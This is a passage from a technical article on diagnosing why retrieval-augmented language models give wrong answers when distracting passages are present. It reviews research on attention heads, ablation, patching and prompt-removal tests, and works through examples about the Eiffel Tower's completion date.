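| | Logit of the correct token | Logit of the distracting token | Lead | Average rank of the distracting token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
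| Distractor | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| No distractor, heads off | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| Distractor, heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

Switching the heads off undid most of the distracting token's rise. The correct token's lead over the distracting token recovered by 179%, so the lead ended up larger than it had been without a distractor. The search rewarded a larger lead, even beyond the original value. The correct token ranked first in all four conditions, so the experiment on capitals shows that the heads affect the size of its lead, but not that they cause wrong answers.

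The side effects were small. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about 3%.

### Shared heads or separate ones

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation, with some overlap, and concluded that entrainment heads are relation-specific. If so, a retrieval system would need a separate set of heads for every kind of question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that conclusion on 19 relations in four families, including part–whole relations and categories. Their distractors are true sentences about something else, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only prompts where the distractor cut the correct token's lead by at least 0.5, then set 80 heads of Llama-3.1-8B to zero and measured the recovery.

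| How they chose the 80 heads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all relations together | 146% |
| Search on the tested relation | 140% |
| Search on the tested relation's family | 131% |
| The same family search, without the heads from the search over all relations | 96% |
| Heads that the searches rarely found | 8% |
| Random heads | −9% |

A single set of 80 heads, found by searching over all relations, worked about as well as sets tailored to each relation, and 75 of the 80 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. But heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family, and worst on other families. The lead still rose by 2.80 on average on other families, compared with 4.72 on the same relation.

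Turning off the shared heads also did less damage than turning off a set found on a single relation. On relations from outside the benchmark, with no distractor, the correct token was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time before any change, 84.1% with the shared heads off, and 78.5% on average with a single-relation set off. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model uses to recall facts of that kind. Searches on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B again found a large core of shared heads.

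### Whole sentences

Answers are usually longer than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model is to produce a sentence when that sentence is already in its prompt. Their measure was the average gain in log-probability per token. The gain was positive in their tests of 26 models, and it mostly shrank as models got larger.

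They then trained head switches on six models, one set for each of 16 relations, and defined the shared heads as those that at least eight of the sets switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of all heads. The table averages the six models:

| Heads switched off | Gain for the repeated sentence | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, as many as the shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
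| Set for the tested relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Ablating the sets for single relations eliminated almost all of the entrainment, but accuracy with the irrelevant sentence rose by only 1.4 points, partly because ablating them also damages the model when there is nothing to distract it. In the ablated model, the sentence still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, about half of the 16.8-point drop in the original model. Much of the harm from an irrelevant sentence therefore doesn't come from the model's tendency to repeat it.

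### The intrusion pathway

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines why irrelevant text can lower the logit of the correct answer. In its running example, putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of Berlin by 1.1, although the added sentence suggests no other capital. A higher logit for "Computers" could make Berlin less probable, but it wouldn't explain why Berlin's own logit fell. The study covers five models of up to 8 billion parameters, with irrelevant prefixes of about 12 or 100 tokens.

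The prefix didn't erase what the model had stored about Germany. MLPs still added related information to the country's token, and also to the prefix's words. Some heads copied the prefix's words to the answer position. Other heads in the middle layers, which attend to text that could answer the question, gave the prefix little attention. About 1% of their attention went to unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt.

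Kukreja and colleagues next patched the outputs of all the heads in the middle third of the layers with values from the run without a prefix, at the answer position only. They report that this recovered 41% to 90% of the logit the correct token had lost. That range excludes Qwen2.5-7B, where the short prefix had raised the correct token's logit and the recovery with the long prefix was −6%, with a wide margin of error. Blocking the same heads from reading the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17, although the prefixes had lowered it by 0.4 to 1.9.

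When a head is blocked from attending to the prefix, it divides its attention among the remaining tokens, the same ones it would have in the clean run. If their vectors had also been the same, blocking would have reproduced the clean output almost exactly. It didn't, so the prefix must already have changed those vectors, either in earlier layers or through the question's tokens. An attention map of the middle layers, drawn from the answer position, would not show this change.

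Patching the whole middle block isn't a practical remedy. It requires a clean run, and when the prefix contained the answer, it removed 33% to 87% of the prefix's benefit.

#### Choosing the intrusion heads

To find a smaller target, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head on prompts with an irrelevant prefix:

```
score = average of (attention to the prefix × drop in the head's direct contribution to the correct token)
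```

The score multiplies a head's attention to the irrelevant prefix by the drop in its direct logit attribution, with negative drops counted as zero. The top-scoring heads are called intrusion heads. Their attention to irrelevant text follows from how they were chosen, since a head whose contribution weakened without attending to the prefix would score near zero. Neither factor measures the effect of changing a head, so the evidence that these heads matter has to come from the interventions.

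The study also split each head's output into the part read from the prefix and the part read from everything else. Depending on the model, the prefix's tokens supplied between a third and nearly all of the heads' added support for the distracting words, but they took away almost no support from the correct answer. The correct answer lost support mainly because the question's tokens and the answer position itself contributed less. Neutral filler of the same length caused much of this loss, so part of the damage comes from having extra text in the prompt, regardless of its content.

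Kukreja and colleagues also ran two interventions. In the first, with a short prefix, they patched clean outputs into the twenty top-scoring heads. This recovered 18% to 93% of the lost logit in the four models where there was a loss, compared with 2% to 5% for twenty random heads. In the second, they used a form of path patching to test whether the copying heads influence the intrusion heads through their queries. They restored the copying heads' contribution to those queries and left everything else as it was in the distracted run. The correct token's log-probability changed by at most 0.005, so this route seems unimportant.

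They also compared their heads with the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had found for capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads. This is better evidence that the two groups differ than the fact that they share no heads, since two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time.

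#### Masking ten heads

The practical intervention stops about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context from the answer position. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads once, on factual prompts, and left out heads that the model uses to find answers in its context. They then applied the same mask to four other tasks. For comparison, they replaced the whole residual stream at the answer position with the one from a clean run, which they call an oracle patch because a deployed system would have no clean run to copy from. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered:

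| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic with irrelevant quantities) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (two useful passages among others) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (a useful abstract among others) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

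Masking twenty heads did worse, probably because the larger set includes heads that the model also uses to read helpful text.

The 56.9% is an average over very uneven results. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68% of questions correctly with only the useful passages. With eight irrelevant passages added, the mask raised its accuracy from 18% to 47%, but with four added, accuracy stayed at 44%. The GSM-IC figure comes from two models. For PubMedQA, the paper also calculates a figure using only the conditions where all three interventions had results, and gets 45.3% instead of 63.3%. Using that figure would lower the mean to about 52%.

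It is also unclear why the mask works. On the factual prompts, masking ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the correct token's logit by about 0.01, while the prefixes had lowered it by 1.45 and 1.88. Small changes may accumulate over a long answer, or the mask may help through some other effect on longer prompts. In a test closer to retrieval, where an irrelevant prefix came before one containing the answer, masking the whole context in twenty intrusion heads made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

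The oracle patch gives little evidence about where the error arises. Kukreja and colleagues applied it at layer 30 in the three models that have 32 layers. By that layer, the clean run has done almost all of its computation, so the patch mostly inserts the clean run's answer into the model.

### Attention scores paired with interventions

The opposite failure is a wrong answer despite correct passages. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *ReDeEP*, using Llama-2-7B-chat responses that annotators had checked against accurate retrieved text. For each head and each response token, they took the 10% of retrieved tokens with the most attention and scored how similar their final-layer vectors were to the response token's vector. A high score means that the response resembles the text the head attended to. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher on average for faithful responses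 than for unfaithful ones.

A difference in averages like this doesn't show what caused the errors, so Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. The heads that best separated the two kinds of response tended to copy tokens. Adding noise to the attention scores of these copying heads reduced the likelihood of faithful responses much more than adding the same noise to other heads. Increasing the output of certain late MLPs, which they associate with the model's memory, also reduced that likelihood much more than doing the same to other MLPs.

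This shows that faithful answers depend on those heads. Testing whether the unfaithful answers came from a failure in the same heads would require repairing the heads in responses that went wrong. A second experiment came closer to this. When a detector flagged a token as likely to be unfaithful, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late MLPs. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new response in 155 of 450 cases and the old one in 110, with 185 ties. The gain is modest, and because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether the heads or the MLPs were responsible.

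Sun and colleagues also found that the model usually failed because it lost the information after its heads had attended to the right text. An attention map of such an answer would not show this failure.

### Internal states the model would never produce

An ablated or patched model is in a state that no prompt would put it in, and it may behave oddly for that reason alone. Zeroing is the most extreme case. In a check on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi recovered 146% of the lost lead by zeroing the shared heads but 60% by patching clean values into them. The gap can't be attributed to the side effects of zeroing alone, because they zeroed the heads at every token and patched them only at the last one. But undoing a distractor's damage can recover at most 100% of the lost lead, so some of the 146% must come from something else. Hong and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when switching off heads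 made models avoid the suggested option even when it was correct.

Ok and Lee's results give a rough estimate of the damage done by blocking attention itself. When the passage came last, the options could not attend to it, and accuracy was 54.5%. When they put the passage first and blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy was 42.5%. The two figures should have been closer if the block had only withheld the passage from the options. The 12-point gap may come from an attention pattern that did not occur in training, although the prompt order also differs.

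Defenders of patching can reply that clean values are at least ones the model produces, and that Zheng and Shi's 60% is still much larger than the 6.5% from rarely found heads. A patched run still combines parts of two runs, so its state is unnatural, though less so. Checking whether gentler interventions point to the same components would be useful.

### Components that take over

Models sometimes have backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. Suppose a head contributes +1.0 to the margin, and zeroing it makes a later head contribute +0.7 more. The margin falls by only 0.3, so, as with the two rocks, the first head looks less important than it was in the normal run.

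Patching groups of components together reduces the problem of components compensating for one another, which is one reason to search for sets of heads as Niu and colleagues did. Zheng and Shi tested whether their groups of heads compensate for one another by ablating the shared heads, the heads particular to a family and the heads particular to a relation, separately and in every combination. A model that simply added the groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and allowing for interactions between the groups raised this only to 57.8%. The groups therefore showed little sign of compensating for one another, though heads within a group may still do so.

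### The choice of clean prompt

The choice of clean prompt can change which components patching finds, because patching measures the difference between two runs. If the clean prompt leaves out P2, patching finds any component that responds to the passage, including those that would respond to any extra text. If the clean prompt keeps P2 but changes 1958 to 1964, patching finds the components that carry the date but misses those that treat a passage about Tokyo Tower as relevant to the Eiffel Tower.

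Farahani and Johansson show that the choice of clean prompt affects which tokens appear to matter. When they changed the answer in the passage, the effects concentrated on the tokens of that answer. In a second experiment, they kept a false answer in the passage and added noise to the words that name the subject or its relation to the answer. Those words then had clear effects as well, which they interpret as the model checking whether the passage is relevant before copying from it. The experiments measure different steps of the same process, so an investigator has to choose the clean prompt that matches the question, or run both.

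### Finding where a patch works

A patch with high recovery only shows that changing the model at that point changes the answer. That point may be far downstream of the cause, as with the oracle patch at layer 30. Recovery percentages also can't be read as each component's share of the effect. When Kukreja and colleagues restored the outputs of heads and MLPs at the answer position in Llama-3.1-8B with a short prefix, the first third of the layers recovered 6%, the middle third 67% and the last third 94%. These add up to 167% because later layers partly pass on what earlier layers have already changed.

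Most of the studies here used both control heads and held-out prompts, which guard against finding a location by luck but don't show what the component is for. A head that carries 1958 from P2 to the answer position in case A may also carry 1889 from P1 when P2 is absent. Patching it would then correct this answer, but disabling it permanently would break others.

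## Diagnosing a wrong answer: choosing tests, controls and a worked case

An investigator with one wrong answer from a retrieval system can usually find out what to fix without patching anything. It makes sense to start with tests that change only the prompt, and to look inside the model only if those tests leave open something that affects the repair:

1. Run the same prompt again, about 20 times if the model samples its answers. If it answers 1958 only one time in five, any later run has an 80% chance of avoiding the error, so even a useless change to the prompt will usually seem to work.
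2. Remove each passage in turn. If the error disappears along with P2, the answer depended on P2. If the error stays, P2 was not necessary for it, though P2 may still be one of several things that could each have caused it.
3. If no single removal corrects the answer, remove passages together, and then remove all of them. If the error disappears only when two passages are both gone, either one was enough to cause it. If it remains with no passages in the prompt, the model doesn't need the retrieved text to make it.
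4. If a passage matters and its route matters too, block attention to it, first from the answer position and then from every later token. If only the wider block corrects the answer, the answer position did not need to read the passage itself.
5. Patch heads or layers only if someone needs to know which component carried the effect, for example because they plan to change the model.

The run with no passages may need different instructions, because a model told to answer only from the passages will probably decline to answer. It also helps to check that the right answer is in the prompt. If P1 were missing, deleting P2 might only swap one wrong answer for another, and the remedy would be a better search.

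Investigators often skip joint removals, though the diagnosis sometimes depends on them. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, studied 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score by about 0.2, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. For seven of the questions, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. These passages supported right answers, unlike the two copies of a wrong date in the earlier example.

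### What each claim requires

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim about the Eiffel Tower answer. A scored run is one pass in which the investigator reads the probabilities of the two dates. An investigator who can see only the generated text needs perhaps 20 sampled answers in place of each scored run.

| Claim | Least evidence | Access | Scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
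| The model attended to P2 | Attention weights from the original run | Weights | 1 |
| The answer depends on P2 | The prompt with and without P2 | Text only | 2 |
| P2 made 1958 slightly more likely | The same pair, compared by margin | Log-probabilities | 2 |
| The date came from P2 | P2 as it is, and with another date | Text only | 2 |
| P2 and P3 are each enough for the error | Every combination of the two | Text only | 4 |
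| What P2 says matters, not its length or place | P2 deleted, and replaced by several passages of the same length | Text only | 2, plus 1 per replacement |
| P2's content can reach the answer through other tokens | P2 blocked from the answer position, then from every later token | Weights | 3 |
| One head carried part of the effect | That head patched from a clean run, and random heads from the same layer | Weights | 3, plus 1 per random head |
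| Passages like P2 lower accuracy | Many questions with and without such a passage, and an interval | Text only | 2 per question |
| A repair is worth using | New questions with and without the repair, including ones the model gets right | Whatever the repair needs | 2 per question |

### Three errors with the same margin

In case A, the wrong date depends on P2, and in case B, the model learned it in training. Case C is new. Its prompt and its margin are the same, but the answer position hardly attends to P2. (All the numbers are again invented.)

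| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to P2 from the answer position | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Attention to the question from the answer position | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Margin with all three passages | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Without P1 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +2.4 |
| Without P2 | −3.2 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| Without P3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Without P2 and P3 | not needed | +0.7 | not needed |
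| No passages | not needed | +2.5 | not needed |
| Answer position cannot read P2 | +0.5 | not needed | +0.7 |
| Of the later tokens, only the answer position can read P2 | +0.4 | not needed | −2.6 |
| No later token can read P2 | −3.2 | not needed | −2.9 |

In case A, four runs are enough to choose a repair, because removing P2 gives the right date and removing anything else doesn't. The three blocks test how P2 causes the error. The model still answers 1958 when the answer position can't read P2, and also when the answer position is the only later position that can, so either the direct or the indirect route is enough by itself. The map highlighted the right passage, but the direct reading it showed wasn't necessary for the error.

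In case B, no single removal corrects the answer, so the cause could be the model's memory, or P3 could be repeating the wrong date. Removing P2 and P3 together leaves the margin at +0.7, which rules out P3 as a second source. With no passages at all, the margin rises to +2.5, so the model gives the wrong date unaided, and P1 was pushing it toward the right date but not enough to correct the answer. Filtering out P2 would not help. It would be better to give the model more passages with the right date, or to tell it more firmly to follow them. There is no point in blocking attention to P2, because removing P2 has almost no effect to trace.

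In case C, removing only the most heavily attended passage, P1 (weight 0.18), makes the margin worse. Removing P2 corrects the answer, even though P2 has the lowest weight of the three. Stopping the answer position from reading P2 changes almost nothing, but letting only the answer position read P2 almost fully corrects the answer. The tokens between P2 and the answer position must therefore have read the date and passed it on.

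A patch can locate them. The investigator replaces P2 with neutral text of the same length, runs this clean prompt (margin −2.9), and stores the residual streams of the question's tokens at a middle layer. Patching these into the distracted run lowers the margin from +0.8 to −2.2, which recovers 81% of the difference between the two runs. The same patch at P3's tokens lowers it only to +0.6, which recovers 5%. So most of P2's effect passed through the question's tokens by that layer. The diagnosis took ten runs, but four would have been enough to identify which passage to filter out.

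Case C resembles what Huynh and colleagues measured with distracting images. The answer position gave images at most 13% of its attention in any layer, on average, while its attention to the question peaked at 46% in layer 14 of 28. That layer is in the band where blocking the text tokens from attending to the distractors corrected the most errors. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found a similar pattern in text alone, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to images. The paper studied how a model carries information about whether a word is singular or plural from one word to another. Cutting the direct attention link lowered performance by only about 10%, while cutting every token's attention to the first word had a much larger effect. Cutting attention in any single layer did almost nothing, so blocking one layer is a poor test of whether a route matters.

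### When only the prompt can change

The first three steps can also be carried out on closed models, which users can reach only through the maker's interface. Jain and Vedam ran their tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as well as on Qwen3-8B. They gave each model the five best-matching passages for a question, then removed one, replaced it with a non-supporting one, or added a second copy of it. Over 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-5.2 answered 69% correctly with the original passages, 48% after the removal, 49% after the replacement and 67% after the duplication. Jain and Vedam edited a supporting passage wherever they could, so these figures measure dependence on good evidence, not distraction. The same edits would work on a suspected distractor.

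If only the model's text output is available, 20 sampled answers from each prompt are enough for case A. About 14 of the 20 would be 1958 with P2 in the prompt, and about one would be without it. Detecting the tiny difference in case B would take several thousand answers.

Like an attention map, a model's own list of the passages it used can suggest which passage to remove first, but the list may be wrong. Jain and Vedam cite a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on. Jain and Vedam also asked for such a list and gave it half the weight in their measure of how far a run changed. A model can't sensibly list a passage that has been removed, so the measure will tend to be high after a removal even if the passage played no part in the answer.

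Blocking and patching aren't possible here, though changing the order of the prompt is a crude substitute for case C. If the question comes before the passages, its tokens can't attend to P2, so an error that travelled through them should weaken. But putting the passage last lowered accuracy by about 15 points in Ok and Lee's models, so a changed answer could have other explanations. Any text after the passages could also still relay the date.

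*RAG-Stress* (2026) shows roughly how many requests a systematic test that changes only the prompt can take. For each of 500 trivia questions, it used one request with no passages and twelve with clean or edited versions of the retrieved text, some with the key passage moved. That came to 6,500 requests per model. The models ran locally, but the design doesn't require this, so *RAG-Stress* interprets its rates only as facts about the models' output.

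### An audit of 1,190 wrong answers

A single diagnosis doesn't show how often distracting text is to blame. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, measured this by testing two repairs on each wrong answer: adding the supporting passages that the search missed, and deleting passages that don't support the answer. Du kept the question, the order of the passages and the model fixed, and ran the original prompt, one with each repair, and one with both. When the search had already found all the support, Du ran only the original prompt and the one with deletions.

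The audit began with 19,981 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which both require facts from several passages. Qwen3-4B gave 11,105 wrong answers that met the conditions for the test. Du selected 1,200 of them by a fixed scrambling of their identifiers before generating any of the responses, which prevents anyone from favouring the cases that turn out well. Ten of these errors did not recur when Du ran the original prompt again, although the decoding involved no random sampling. Among the other 1,190, the repairs had these effects:

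| What corrected the answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% |
| Adding support, but not deleting other passages | 12.8% |
| Deleting passages, but not adding support | 10.8% |
| Only both together | 7.5% |
| Either one | 2.1% |
| Inconsistent, such as one repair undoing the other | 2.3% |

Deleting unhelpful passages corrected 13.6% of the errors (95% interval 11.7% to 15.5%). The rate was 18.5% when all the supporting passages were already in the prompt, the situation closest to the Eiffel Tower example. Adding supporting passages corrected 32.8% of the errors in which some were missing. For this small model on these difficult questions, most errors were not fixed by either repair. Some of these may come from false memories, as in case B, and others from a failure to combine the facts.

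A change in length or position could also have corrected some answers. In a separate sample, Du compared each repair with a sham edit that matched its length and position but not its content. The real repairs did better by 22.3 percentage points when adding support and by 10.1 points when deleting passages.

Du also tested whether the outcome could be predicted from the failed run alone. A classifier given the question, all the passages and the wrong answer found some signal about which repairs would work. But it predicted the full pattern of outcomes correctly for 63.7% of the errors, slightly below the 64.6% achieved by always guessing the most common pattern. The classifier did not use attention maps, so they might still have helped. The result suggests that reading a failed run is a poor substitute for changing the prompt and running it again.

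The audit deletes all the unhelpful passages at once, so it doesn't identify which one caused an error. It also requires knowing which passages support the right answer, information that a benchmark provides but a working system usually doesn't. And because it includes only wrong answers, it doesn't measure how many right answers the same deletions would make wrong.

### Controls

Du's sham edits control for length and position, but the replacement text also needs to be chosen carefully, because random text is not neutral. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave Gemma3-27B trivia questions that it could answer without retrieval, each with one passage retrieved for a different question. The version trained to follow instructions declined to answer 97.6% of the time and was right 1.7% of the time. The base version, without that training, declined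 3.8% of the time and was right 89.4% of the time.

In case B, replacing all three passages with random ones could therefore produce a refusal. An investigator who counted that as a repaired error would blame the passages for a mistake that came from memory. Counting refusals separately avoids this. The risk is probably smaller when P1 stays in the prompt, because Yeh and Li found that one relevant passage made the model's internal states much less sensitive to the noise around it.

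Claims about heads need a comparison with other heads. Hong and colleagues switched off 83 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that a search had linked to distraction, and compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads in each layer. These are the accuracies (in %), with the random figures averaged over five draws:

| Heads switched off | No added sentence | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the right option |
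|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 40.2 | 71.3 |
| 83 chosen heads | 55.8 | 58.8 | 22.3 |
| 83 random heads, same layers | 40.4 | 26.3 | 57.7 |

Switching off 83 random heads lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by 21 points, so a drop in accuracy after a large ablation is weak evidence about the particular heads involved. The chosen heads clearly differ from random ones, since switching them off helps against misleading sentences. But it also lowers accuracy with a helpful sentence to below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. In the Eiffel Tower example, the equivalent check would be to put the right date in P2 and confirm that the intervention doesn't push the model away from it.

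Any search over heads or settings also needs to be tested on questions that weren't used in the search. Hong and colleagues compared up to 130 sets of heads per model, and the best of 130 will look good partly by luck, so they chose the sets on one group of questions and measured them on another. They did the same for EXCISE, their method for blocking a suspected distractor. On all three of their main models, its gains were 3 to 5 points larger on the questions used to choose its settings than on the test questions. The two groups of questions may differ for other reasons, but a gain measured only on the first group would have been too high.

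A claim about many questions should rest on a paired comparison, which tests each question with both versions of the prompt. Jain and Vedam did this for 200 questions. They then drew a random sample of 200 from that set, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together, and recorded the difference in accuracy. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For Qwen3-8B, removing a passage lowered accuracy by 30 points, with an interval of 22.5 to 37.5.

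Pairing answers by question matters most when the effect is small. Duplicating a passage left accuracy unchanged at 58.5%, with an interval of 2.5 points either way. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would have widened the interval to nearly 10 points either way, because it would then have included all the variation between easy and hard questions.

Lastly, a repair has to be tested on questions that the model already answers correctly, and the report should count the answers it breaks as well as those it fixes. On ordinary medical questions with no distractor, EXCISE corrected 4.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and spoiled 6.4% of its right ones, which is about 23 corrected and 50 spoiled out of 1,273 questions. Hong and colleagues found nearly the same two rates on another set of medical questions, but the net loss was 4.0 points instead of 2.1. The model started with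 76.1% correct instead of 61.7%, so there were more right answers to spoil. A repair that looks harmless on a weak model can therefore lower accuracy more on a stronger one, even if it breaks the same share of right answers.

### Wording the finding

A report should name the change that the investigator made and what happened to the answer. For the three cases:

| Case | Claims too much | Matches the tests |
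|---|---|---|
| A | "The attention map shows that P2 misled the model." | "The model answers 1958 with P2 in the prompt and 1889 without it. It gives the wrong date whether the answer position or the other later tokens read P2." |
| B | "P2 had no effect." | "The model answers 1958 with P2, without P2 and with no passages at all. The error does not need P2." |
| C | "The question's tokens caused the error." | "The answer depends on P2. Restoring the question's tokens to their state in a run without P2 removed 81% of P2's effect." |

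With a closed model, the sentence for case A would be "14 of 20 answers were 1958 with P2 in the prompt, and 1 of 20 without it," with no mention of attention or any internal route. If the only evidence is an attention map, the report can state that the model put 0.40 of its averaged attention on P2 and that P2's effect is untested. It shouldn't use P2's larger weight as evidence that P2 mattered more than P1, since even the trained score that Hoffer and colleagues tested could not rank two supporting passages by importance.

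The word "cause" is acceptable for a removal test if the report defines it. Du uses the word only for a change in the model's behaviour under a controlled edit, and makes no claim about a mechanism inside the model.

The report should also name the model, because the same prompt can fail for different reasons in different models. Du repeated the audit with four models on 600 of the questions. One question asks for the birthplace of the Italian Baroque composer who wrote a certain Opus 5. The correct answer is Venice, and all four models got it wrong. Adding the missing support corrected all four, while deleting the unhelpful passages corrected Qwen, Gemma and Llama but not Mistral. Saying that the unhelpful passages caused the error would therefore be fair for the first three models but false for Mistral.
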